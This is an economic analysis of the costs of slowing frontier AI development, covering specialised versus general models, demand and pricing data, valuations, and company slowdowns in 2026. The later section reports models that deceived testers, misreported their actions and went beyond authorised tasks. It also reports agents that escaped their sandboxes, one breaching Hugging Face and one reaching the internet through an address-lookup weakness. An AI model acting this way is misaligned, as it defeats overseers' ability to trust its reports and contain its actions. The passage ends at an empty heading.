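At that rate, 10 times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, and 100 times cuts it by 21%. Biology might follow a different curve, and small drops in error have sometimes come with large gains in language models' capabilities. Still, a hundredfold increase in effort doesn't guarantee 100 times as many drugs or discoveries. Much of the extra money would probably have to go into experiments, because computing power can't replace missing measurements.

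Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue for specialisation on theoretical grounds. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method works best on every possible problem. They also point out that tasks can compete for space inside a model, so that training it on one makes it worse at another. In their example, a system that folds both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one built only to fold proteins.

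The theorem is weaker support than it sounds because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, while real scientific problems have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general model can recover the advantage by specialising internally. Some large models already do this by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Their goal is AI that can quickly learn to exceed people at any human task, which could come close to what Aguirre wants to forbid.

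The best theoretical argument for generality comes from statistics, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues present it even though they favour specialisation. Suppose someone wants to estimate $p$ unrelated quantities and has one noisy measurement $X_i$ of each, with noise of variance 1. The obvious method uses each measurement alone. But if $p$ is at least 3, the estimate

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\sum_j X_j^2}\right) X_i$$

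has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. This is Stein's paradox. Each estimate uses all the measurements, and the total improves even though the quantities have nothing to do with each other.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result ignores computing costs and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, whereas general models train on web pages that anyone can tamper with. A more important limit for the biology estimate is that the guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of a quantity very unlike the others can get worse. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether the biology estimate improves or worsens when a model also learns law and programming.

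### General models against specialists

Direct comparisons count more heavily against the estimate. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) introduces a very large general model with scientific training and compares it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.1 to the specialist's 2.6 on predicting how brightly proteins glow, and 72.7 to 19.8 on classifying enzymes by function.

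So general ability can help a model learn much more from the same biology data, which counts against the claim that skills transfer poorly. But the general model was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language. The estimate concerns a specialist with a frontier-sized budget, which Biology-Instruction was not.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tests whether models can reason from images of experimental evidence. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four models specialised in science. The best specialist, Intern-S2 Preview, scored 29.0% and seems to come from the same family as Intern-S1-Pro. Comparisons evidently differ in whether they class such models as generalists or specialists.

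These specialised models are all language models adapted to science. AlphaFold and the weather models are instead each built around one type of data, and general models have not clearly overtaken them. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* compared general models, which designed proteins by operating the established design program Rosetta, with the specialised models ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen. No method was consistently best, but the specialised models cost almost nothing to run.

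In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) found that frontier models can identify a protein's parts and functions from its sequence well above chance, but did not compare the models with specialised tools. General models had more trouble with *SciDesignBench* (2026), a set of design tasks ranging from drug dosing to heat exchangers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 29%, but stronger models have since replaced it.

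General models may matter more as operators of specialised tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether general models could run protein-design software. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on every task that involved running the tools. Other models often identified the right tool but failed to run it properly. On one task, people who already knew such tools scored 0.94, while people with only the minimum qualifications scored 0.72. A general model that supplies the missing experience makes the specialised tool useful to many more laboratories.

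General models and the specialised tools they operate are partly complements, since a better operator increases the value of every tool it can run. A freeze on general models would give up the gains from better operators but keep the existing ones, and a frozen model could become nearly perfect at running known software because the task is bounded. The training data for AlphaFold and the weather models came from laboratories, weather observations and physics, so these systems did not need general models to supply it.

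### Where Tool AI falls short

Carlsmith guesses that Aguirre's plan would sacrifice more benefits than its supporters hope, but he doesn't list which ones. He still warns supporters of restraint not to play down such trade-offs. He also thinks there may be many kinds of narrow or less independent AI that could provide much of the benefit of more dangerous systems.

The records of these systems mostly support Aguirre's guess. Specialised systems do well when someone has already chosen the question, collected the data and found a way to score the answer. General models tend to do better at interpreting messy evidence and combining several tools into a research plan, which require broader ability. Aguirre would leave more of that work to human scientists, with help from existing general models. Progress would then depend more on the number of scientists, and the loss would grow with the length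 of the pause.

Specialisation doesn't eliminate the risk of misuse. A system that designs proteins for medicine may also help someone design a toxin, and *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* concludes that general models already make such tools easier to use. Some of the models it tested refused every task, but users can usually remove such safeguards once a model's weights are public. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on what developers may release. Those limits would also keep the tools from some of the small laboratories that could benefit from them.

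The narrow pause makes this worse by moving money and talent into biology. If its author is right about a factor of 10 to 100, the gain would apply to dangerous biology as well as medicine. If better biology tools doubled Carlsmith's background risk of catastrophe, the safety gain needed to justify another year of waiting on those grounds would also rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The required gain would still be small, but the increase would shorten the period during which waiting is worthwhile, unless the same tools improved vaccines and disease surveillance enough to compensate.

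## Market data on demand for older and newer models

Most efforts to get more value from existing AI would use general models, so sales of these models partly test whether such efforts make the next model less valuable. Whenever a better model appears, a company that has built its accounts department around an older one must decide whether to keep it, buy the new one or switch to something cheaper.

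The most detailed public records of these choices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's usage and price data with benchmark scores and checked some results against data from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology firms, and nearly half of the tokens they used in late 2025 were for programming. These customers probably seek out new models more than most businesses do.

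These developers abandoned old models quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had been on sale in February. But most of the newer models they chose were well below the frontier. On a scale where the best model scored above 0.7, the median token in December came from a model that scored 0.44, up from 0.30 in January. Even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model that scored about 0.6.

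The average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, although the price of any given level of ability fell steeply. Buyers therefore used falling prices to get better models rather than to save money. The study's later journal version, quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". This is evidence against the idea that buyers will settle for a fixed level of ability, but it also means much of the improvement they bought in 2025 came from models below the frontier.

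How much ability buyers want depends on the work. The models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Translation looks like one of the uses with a ceiling described in the section on formal models, since its users could have bought better models but mostly didn't. Prices don't closely match difficulty. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and only $0.16 for legal work, even though legal work isn't simple.

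New models also differed in where their usage came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models fell little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and well below the frontier, seemed to bring in new use instead. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, so other events could explain part of the pattern. But if the comparisons are right, much of the demand for a new frontier model comes from the seller's existing customers, who might have stayed with the old model if nobody had offered a better one.

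More recent figures from OpenRouter look similar. Tunguz, a technology investor, calculated that in one week of August 2026 the average token came from a model about 23% behind the best one available anywhere. The average price was about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they probably understate use of frontier models.

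Users can prefer a cheaper model and still value a better one. Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of AI answers to estimate how much consumers benefit from AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the benefit to each user, beyond what they paid, rose by $37 to $53 a month, and better model intelligence accounted for 61% of the rise for the average user. By that estimate, freezing model intelligence in 2024 would have cost the average user roughly $23 to $32 a month by 2025. The draft is preliminary, and people may choose the better of two answers without being willing to pay more for it.

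### The slow uptake of Fable 5

Anthropic's June 2026 release of Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, tested how much businesses would pay for the best model. Two months later, Fable 5 accounted for 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic's models and had stopped gaining share, Fortune (2026) reported, using data from Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bill payments. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* adds that businesses spent far more on the older, cheaper Opus 4.8.

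Some of this was probably due to obstacles other than price. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the US government had limited the model's rollout and that data retention rules put some customers off. Opus 5, which cost less and came out in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. Many customers who passed over Fable 5 seem to have wanted a newer model at a price they thought reasonable, so passing it over didn't necessarily mean they were content with what they had.

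In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that frontier models accounted for 45% of the tokens its customers bought, down from a peak of 53% in August but higher than at the start of July. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. They mostly chose mid-priced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering *open models*, whose weights anyone can download and run.

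Frontier models' share of tokens understates their share of revenue when they cost more per token than other models. For example, if frontier tokens cost three times as much as others and made up 45% of the total, they would bring in 71% of revenue.

Sellers also influence what customers buy. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ramp economist Ara Kharazian argues that Anthropic gains by steering users to expensive models even where cheaper ones would do. Some frontier model revenue may therefore reflect defaults and salesmanship more than what customers need.

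The high price of Fable 5 also had an effect that supports the argument for restraint. Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026), writes that it used to feel silly to spend much time improving a programming harness, because a new model would soon arrive at the same price or less and cover up most of the problems. He found Fable 5 excellent, but it was so expensive that his team began working out which tasks could go to cheaper models. A freeze would presumably have the same effect on a much larger scale, since nobody could buy a better model at any price. This is one man's account, but it fits the earlier point about how briefly companies work on each model.

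### Most customers and most revenue

A week or two after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, the trade publication PYMNTS asked several business people what a slowdown would mean. In the resulting article, *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, head of the software company Savvi AI, said that most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models. She thinks AI companies could make more money by selling what they already have, because training costs billions and most clients use far less than the full capacity of the advanced models.

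Mikhailov offers no data for this claim. The OpenRouter figures and the shallow use described in the section on surveys make it plausible, but it concerns the number of customers, and AI companies' revenue is spread very unevenly across them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports Ramp's finding that the top 1% of customers supply 80% of enterprise revenue at each company. Ramp infers this from its own clients' payments, not from the AI companies' accounts, and the figure excludes consumers.

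Both claims can be true. Suppose 100 customers pay $100 million in total. One pays $80 million, including $60 million for frontier models, and the other 99 pay a combined $20 million for older models. Then 99% of customers use no frontier model, but frontier models bring in 60% of the revenue.

It is less certain that the real top 1% buys that way, because Ramp doesn't report spending by model for this group and the other evidence is indirect. Two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when its annualised revenue reached $5 billion in 2025, and programmers choose models closer to the frontier than other users do. But Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* finds that the heaviest spenders combine several frontier models with platforms that also supply cheap open ones. It puts monthly spending per employee at $7,449 for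 the top 1% and $11.38 for the median firm.

The heaviest spenders' spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 in Ramp's revised figures. Kharazian calls this a "crack in the AI thesis" in Fortune (2026), though Ramp notes that many engineers take holidays in August and that its estimates for such a small group are volatile.

Because of this concentration, satisfying a thousand hospitals with existing models would at first barely change the revenue that depends on frontier models, though it could matter later. If the 99 smaller customers in the example came to spend five times as much on older models, the share of revenue from frontier models would fall from 60% to 33%. The company would then depend less on its next model, but it would also have 80% more revenue, some of which it could spend on training.

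### Price cuts and rebound

Rebound is easiest to see with a single buyer. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, so it pays $1,000. If the price halves to $5 and the company doubles its use to 200 million tokens, it still pays $1,000. Its spending rises only if its use more than doubles.

Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it stays constant, a price change from $p_0$ to $p_1$ multiplies spending by

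$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Halving the price therefore raises spending if $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and lowers it if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The table applies this formula to published estimates, all from OpenRouter data. The last two columns are calculations, not results from the studies.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Use if price halves | Spending if price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
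| *State of AI*, comparing different models | about 0.06 | +4% | −48% |
| Demirer and colleagues, no control for model quality | 0.55 | +46% | −27% |
| Demirer and colleagues, comparing sellers of the same model | 1.08 | +111% | +6% |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred estimate | 1.11 | +116% | +8% |

The lowest estimate of price sensitivity comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, which finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compares cheap models with expensive ones, which are generally better. Better models can sell well despite their higher prices, so this comparison makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

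Demirer and colleagues hold quality nearly constant by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model. They estimate an elasticity of 1.11 from the remaining differences in price. An independent newsletter analysis, whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, also finds an elasticity of almost exactly one.

An elasticity of 1.11 between sellers doesn't mean that cheaper AI raises total spending, because a customer who switches to a cheaper seller adds to that seller's sales without using any more AI. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some customers, partly by price, which makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against rebound in the short run.

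The long run could be different, because companies need time to find new uses and rebuild their work around them. Demirer and colleagues make this point, and the enormous growth in use since 2023 is consistent with it. Vercel, which routes requests between software and AI models, gives a recent example in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, yet spending rose by 37%, so use rose by about 59%. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be above 3. But much of the growth probably came from new customers and more demanding software that would have appeared at the old price too.

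Ramp's figures are less favourable to the sellers. The effective price its customers pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, a drop of 41%. Use would have to rise by 69% to keep revenue level. Ramp reports that growth in volume had so far made up for lower prices but might not continue to.

So the existing estimates don't establish that cheaper access increases total spending, though most people in the industry seem to assume it does. The estimates also measure responses to price, while getting more value from a model mostly makes it more useful at a given price. Better tools and reorganised work increase demand at every price, so spending can rise even with a price elasticity well below 1. The software company that doubled its pull requests, for instance, raised its spending per developer on Claude Code about twentyfold. Greater usefulness therefore looks more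 likely than lower prices to cause rebound, at least over the next few years.

### How quickly an ability becomes cheap

The price of once-frontier AI abilities has fallen very fast, but the measured rate depends on what is held fixed. Demirer and colleagues find that the cheapest model with a GPT-4-level benchmark score cost about a thousandth as much after two years, a fall of about 32-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold decline in token prices using data from 2020 to 2026, which averages about threefold a year over six years. It also finds that the decline accelerated after May 2024, when competition became the main cause.

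Benchmark scores may exaggerate how far the price of GPT-4-level performance has fallen. A cheap model can match GPT-4 on tests that its developers prepared for and still be worse at a customer's actual work. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score, yet their share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to only 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Either customers see differences that the tests don't measure, or they distrust open models for other reasons, such as privacy or poor support.

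Open models are also getting closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In Tunguz's data, the best open model had 47.5% of the frontier score in the first thirteen weeks and 70.9% in the last thirteen. This benefits patients and small firms, who soon get access to what only heavy spenders could afford a few months earlier. Ordinary users would also lose less from a freeze than it first appears, since much of what they would have received in the following year already exists and only needs to become cheaper.

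The same trend makes a pause more threatening to frontier companies. Today's best models would remain the best on sale, so their heaviest users would probably keep buying at first. But if the rules let others train up to the frozen level, open models could catch up within months, and the leaders would have no better model to justify a higher price. Their customers might then pay them less even while using far more AI.

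### From sales to training runs

Total spending on AI is large but uncertain. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector jobs outside farming gives about $280 billion. In an interview published as excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026. The two totals measure different things, since the $280 billion includes all kinds of AI and is based on firms' plans.

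Only part of that money reaches companies that train frontier models, and they spend much of what they receive on the chips and electricity needed to serve customers. They also have to invest heavily in training a model before they can sell it. Suppose, hypothetically, that wider use of existing models brings a company an extra $10 billion a year. If serving those customers costs $5 billion and the company puts half of the remainder into training, its training budget grows by $2.5 billion.

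The effect on investors could be larger. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, compares the companies' valuations in their spring 2026 funding rounds with their sales at the time. Anthropic was valued at about 20 times its annual sales pace and OpenAI at about 35 times. If investors valued the extra $10 billion in sales at 20 times, the company would be worth $200 billion more, and selling new shares worth 5% of that increase would raise another $10 billion. Peterson warns that these ratios are rough, and investors would probably pay less for sales growth without the prospect of better models.

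Peterson also calculates how much revenue each company would need in ten years to justify its valuation. The sales figures come from the companies and are unaudited. The cash margin is the revenue left after all costs, including research and training.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $852 billion (March) | $965 billion (May) |
| Annual sales pace at the time | about $24 billion | above $47 billion |
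| Needed in year ten, 15% discount rate and 25% cash margin | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Needed in year ten, 10% discount rate and 40% cash margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue has since risen to over $40 billion, up 35% in the quarter to date, and attributes the jump to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 thus seems to have added more to OpenAI's revenue than the company gained in the first half of the year. But GPT-5.6 was also much cheaper than Fable 5, so the jump could reflect its price as well as its ability.

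These companies still depend heavily on investors. OpenAI's March round brought commitments of $122 billion, about five times its annualized revenue. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expects that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend $278 billion more than it takes in. Anthropic had operating losses of over $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, though later reports describe better earnings. For now, value extraction probably helps fund frontier development more by raising investors' expectations than by generating profits.

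In Peterson's main calculation, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. Deployment of existing models could provide much of the growth before then, but to stay profitable after that, a company needs some protection against cheaper rivals, most obviously a lead in capability. *AI Premium*, a study of AI use and share prices, similarly finds that shares that moved most closely with growth in AI use earned higher returns, and that this premium was large for use of closed, frontier-oriented models. The best-performing strategy in its abstract earned 0.64% a week, which would be about a third per year, so the result may largely reflect an unusual period.

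Companies also make commitments that are hard to reverse. Peterson reports that Anthropic has infrastructure obligations of at least $518 billion over about a decade and must pay roughly 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity. That gives it a strong reason to find more customers for its existing models. It has promised $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers fit AI into their work. But chips bought to serve customers can often train models too, and a company with spare capacity would be tempted to use it for training.

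Serving customers may already be taking chips away from research, causing the short-run slowdown that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in mid-2026 that they couldn't meet demand, and the head of Amazon expected the shortage to last through 2027. But the shortage also encourages more chip orders, so it probably delays frontier progress by months at most.

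### Whether progress now slows progress later

A discussion in February 2023 addressed how much these incentives make later AI arrive sooner. The AI safety company Conjecture had published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which criticised the idea that safety researchers should draw out as much ability as possible from existing models. It mainly criticised alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that untapped ability creates an *overhang*, in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress is faster and more abrupt when they catch up.

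Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He guessed that making AI look one year better would bring later milestones forward by only about half a year, because progress also depends on things that take time regardless, such as building chips, training researchers, scaling up investment and developing products. People would also have already found some of the easy gains, leaving fewer for later.

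His guess implies a simple trade-off. Suppose that making AI look a year better removes one year of relatively safe early time and brings the final, most dangerous stage forward by $a$ years. The world then gets $1 - a$ extra years close to that stage, when safety researchers have more relevant systems to study. If each late year is worth $w$ early ones, the exchange breaks even when

$$w(1-a) = 1$$

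A late year must be worth two early ones if $a$ is 0.5, and five if $a$ is 0.8. Christiano thought late years were considerably more valuable, but by 2023 he still considered faster progress probably harmful on balance, although less harmful than people might assume.

Conjecture objected that nobody can separate using up an overhang from discovering new abilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step before answering. A small group of hobbyists knew the trick for years. Once it became widely known, AI companies started training models to do it, which made the next models better. Much of the work on harnesses could likewise be used to train better models, which would make $a$ larger.

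Other commenters questioned both sides. One pointed out in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that early gains needn't compound as Conjecture's graph suggested, because skipping a year of steady exponential growth brings every later milestone exactly one year closer. Another thought closing an overhang was clearly good only if someone would almost certainly close it anyway and the impressive results didn't attract extra investment. A researcher from AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, mentioned preliminary, unpublished data in which large advances had no effect on the later rate of progress. That counts against Christiano's main claim, though the researcher stressed that the work was very rough.

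Nobody has measured $a$, and Christiano's guess is more than three years old. When he made it, investors were only starting to notice language models, so a striking demonstration could still attract a lot of new money. Investors now finance the leading companies on an enormous scale, and one more useful product may change their expectations less. But sales now pay for a much larger part of AI development, and wider use raises sales directly.

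The guess also assumes that development continues. Under an enforced pause, better use of existing models would still bring out whatever ability people had overlooked in them, but chips and money would keep accumulating. The first training runs after the pause could then be far larger than the last ones before it, unless the agreement also limited chip purchases or how quickly training could resume.

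## Company slowdowns of 2026 and what they cost

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily held back some frontier work. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of what restraint costs a company.

| Company and dates | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos, its strongest model at the time | Anthropic lifted the hold in June |
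| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | The first stop lasted two weeks; the large run went ahead on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | OpenAI set a condition (more safeguards) instead of a date |
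| OpenAI, 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI gave no new date |
| Anthropic, November to January | Start of training for its next model, and general release of some newer ones | Training is due to start in January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

Both companies kept selling their released models during the stops. The stops were short, and most followed a safety incident or a failed safety test. Each company also had annualised revenue above $40 billion by August. These cases are therefore reasonable evidence of what a few weeks of caution cost a rich company, but poor evidence of what a two-year pause would cost, or what a pause would cost a company with weak sales.

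### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name.

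Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence makes an agent much more useful on long jobs, so OpenAI did give up something of value. But an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a worse product. A hospital could hardly let it manage appointments unsupervised, for example, so the lost value was probably smaller than the model's raw ability would suggest.

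Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. By OpenAI's own measure, the model already on sale did well at the kind of thing its successor got wrong. But Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

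OpenAI also offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says comes close to Astra at about one-fifth of the cost. This looks like the situation advocates of restraint hope for, in which a cheaper model does most of what users need and they can wait for the stronger one.

In principle, Sol should have made it cheaper for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Astra alone would have earned a profit of 10, Sol alone earns 6, and the two together would earn 12 because they compete for some of the same customers. Shelving Astra then costs OpenAI 10 without Sol and 6 with it. The saving comes entirely from the overlap in customers. If the two models served different customers, shelving Astra would cost 10 with or without Sol.

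Sol probably helps customers more than it helps OpenAI's sales. If it sells at a fifth of Astra's price, customers who choose it have to use five times as much for OpenAI to earn the same revenue.

It is harder to judge whether Sol influenced the decision. Jain's reported reasons all concern how the model behaved in tests. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny, partly because, as Rai reports, one of its experimental models had got into an Australian health database. Releasing a model it knew was more deceptive would have been reckless even if it had nothing else to sell. In the same month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and a cheaper product cannot make up for lost training. On this evidence, OpenAI probably made the decision because of the test results, and having Sol at most made it easier.

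OpenAI's competitive position should also have made shelving an upgrade more damaging, because its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, trailed on at least one well-known ranking. Willison quotes scores from Artificial Analysis that put the model at 61 on a general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and also behind a new model from Meta. GPT-6 Astra did better on other tests, however.

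GPT-6.1 Astra had never earned anything, so dropping it couldn't visibly reduce OpenAI's revenue. The cost of dropping it is the sales OpenAI might have made and the customers who may choose a rival's model instead.

### The training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* links the pause to OpenAI agents that had escaped their intended environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. 80,000 Hours instead links it to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Both could be right, since OpenAI stopped several things that month for overlapping reasons.

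80,000 Hours calls the August pause "an expensive decision" but gives no figure. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, six days after it let its largest training run go ahead. If the pause delayed Astra at all, customers waited a few extra weeks. The loss to OpenAI could be larger, because a delayed training run also delays whatever OpenAI would have built on it.

The September pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in how the system looked up internet addresses. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added precautions. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so this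 pause and the shelved release were separate decisions.

Halting tool use may have hurt OpenAI more than leaving training chips idle did. Its agents do a lot of its research, and without tools they can't run code or start experiments.

Anthropic had its own incidents in cybersecurity tests. In August it paused higher-risk training environments (the practice tasks and simulated computers on which its models learn) and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In the formal models, restraint cost least when it freed labour for deployment, whereas Anthropic moved labour from product work to safety. Some of that work could still help deployment, since a hospital worried about leaked records may care more about privacy than about new features, but Anthropic did not move the engineers for that purpose.

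The same thing happened in November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff were moving to safety. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* describes dozens of employees moving from developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. One would expect this from a pause meant to let safety catch up, but it means that no company has yet tried slowing development and moving the freed labour into deployment.

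### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Much of the coverage on 30 November described this as a delay to the release of its next model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security problem had caused it. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. HuffPost Greece adds that Anthropic may extend the postponement if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

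Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's products arrived on schedule. The company released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Nobody outside the company can check when pretraining would otherwise have started. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

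Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, or roughly $90 billion at a market value of around $1.3 trillion. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, by contrast, models a pause in which frontier laboratories lose 69% of their value. The rise is very weak evidence that investors don't mind restraint. They had known about the delay from the prospectus since October. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, according to Tech Trenches. And the stock was volatile. The company had briefly been valued at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, eleven days earlier.

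The earlier hold on Mythos is more informative, because it lasted about four months and concerned a finished model. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company's annual sales pace passed $47 billion in May, while Mythos was still on hold. Anthropic could therefore grow very fast on weaker models, which is encouraging for the argument. But more sales of older models don't restore the lead that Amodei described losing.

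These are also Anthropic's own accounts of its sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

### What Amodei wants the time for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue under this plan, but companies would have more time to make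 each model safe.

His case for slowing down draws on existing models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", by which he means insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong with it. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed uses for the extra time: better operations, alignment with human values, understanding what happens inside models, and more testing. None of these is about getting more economic value out of the models.

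Amodei proposes to lower the cost of restraint through coordination. He expects that if all the leading companies slow down together, none will sacrifice its commercial advantage. Coordination addresses the positional loss directly, unlike value extraction, but it does nothing for patients who would have benefited from a stronger model. Amodei clearly cares about such patients, since he opens the essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he gives AI's benefits as one reason for rejecting an outright pause.

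One measure announced in November comes close to the pause aimed only at AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule doesn't stop anyone from using the model in medicine or accounting. The weak point of Anthropic's rule, as Tech Trenches argues, is that it exempts safety research and lets Anthropic decide what counts.

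Elon Musk endorsed the September essay but had nearly the opposite kind of slowdown in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers would then go without those capabilities while laboratories continued to advance them.

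### Who expects to pay

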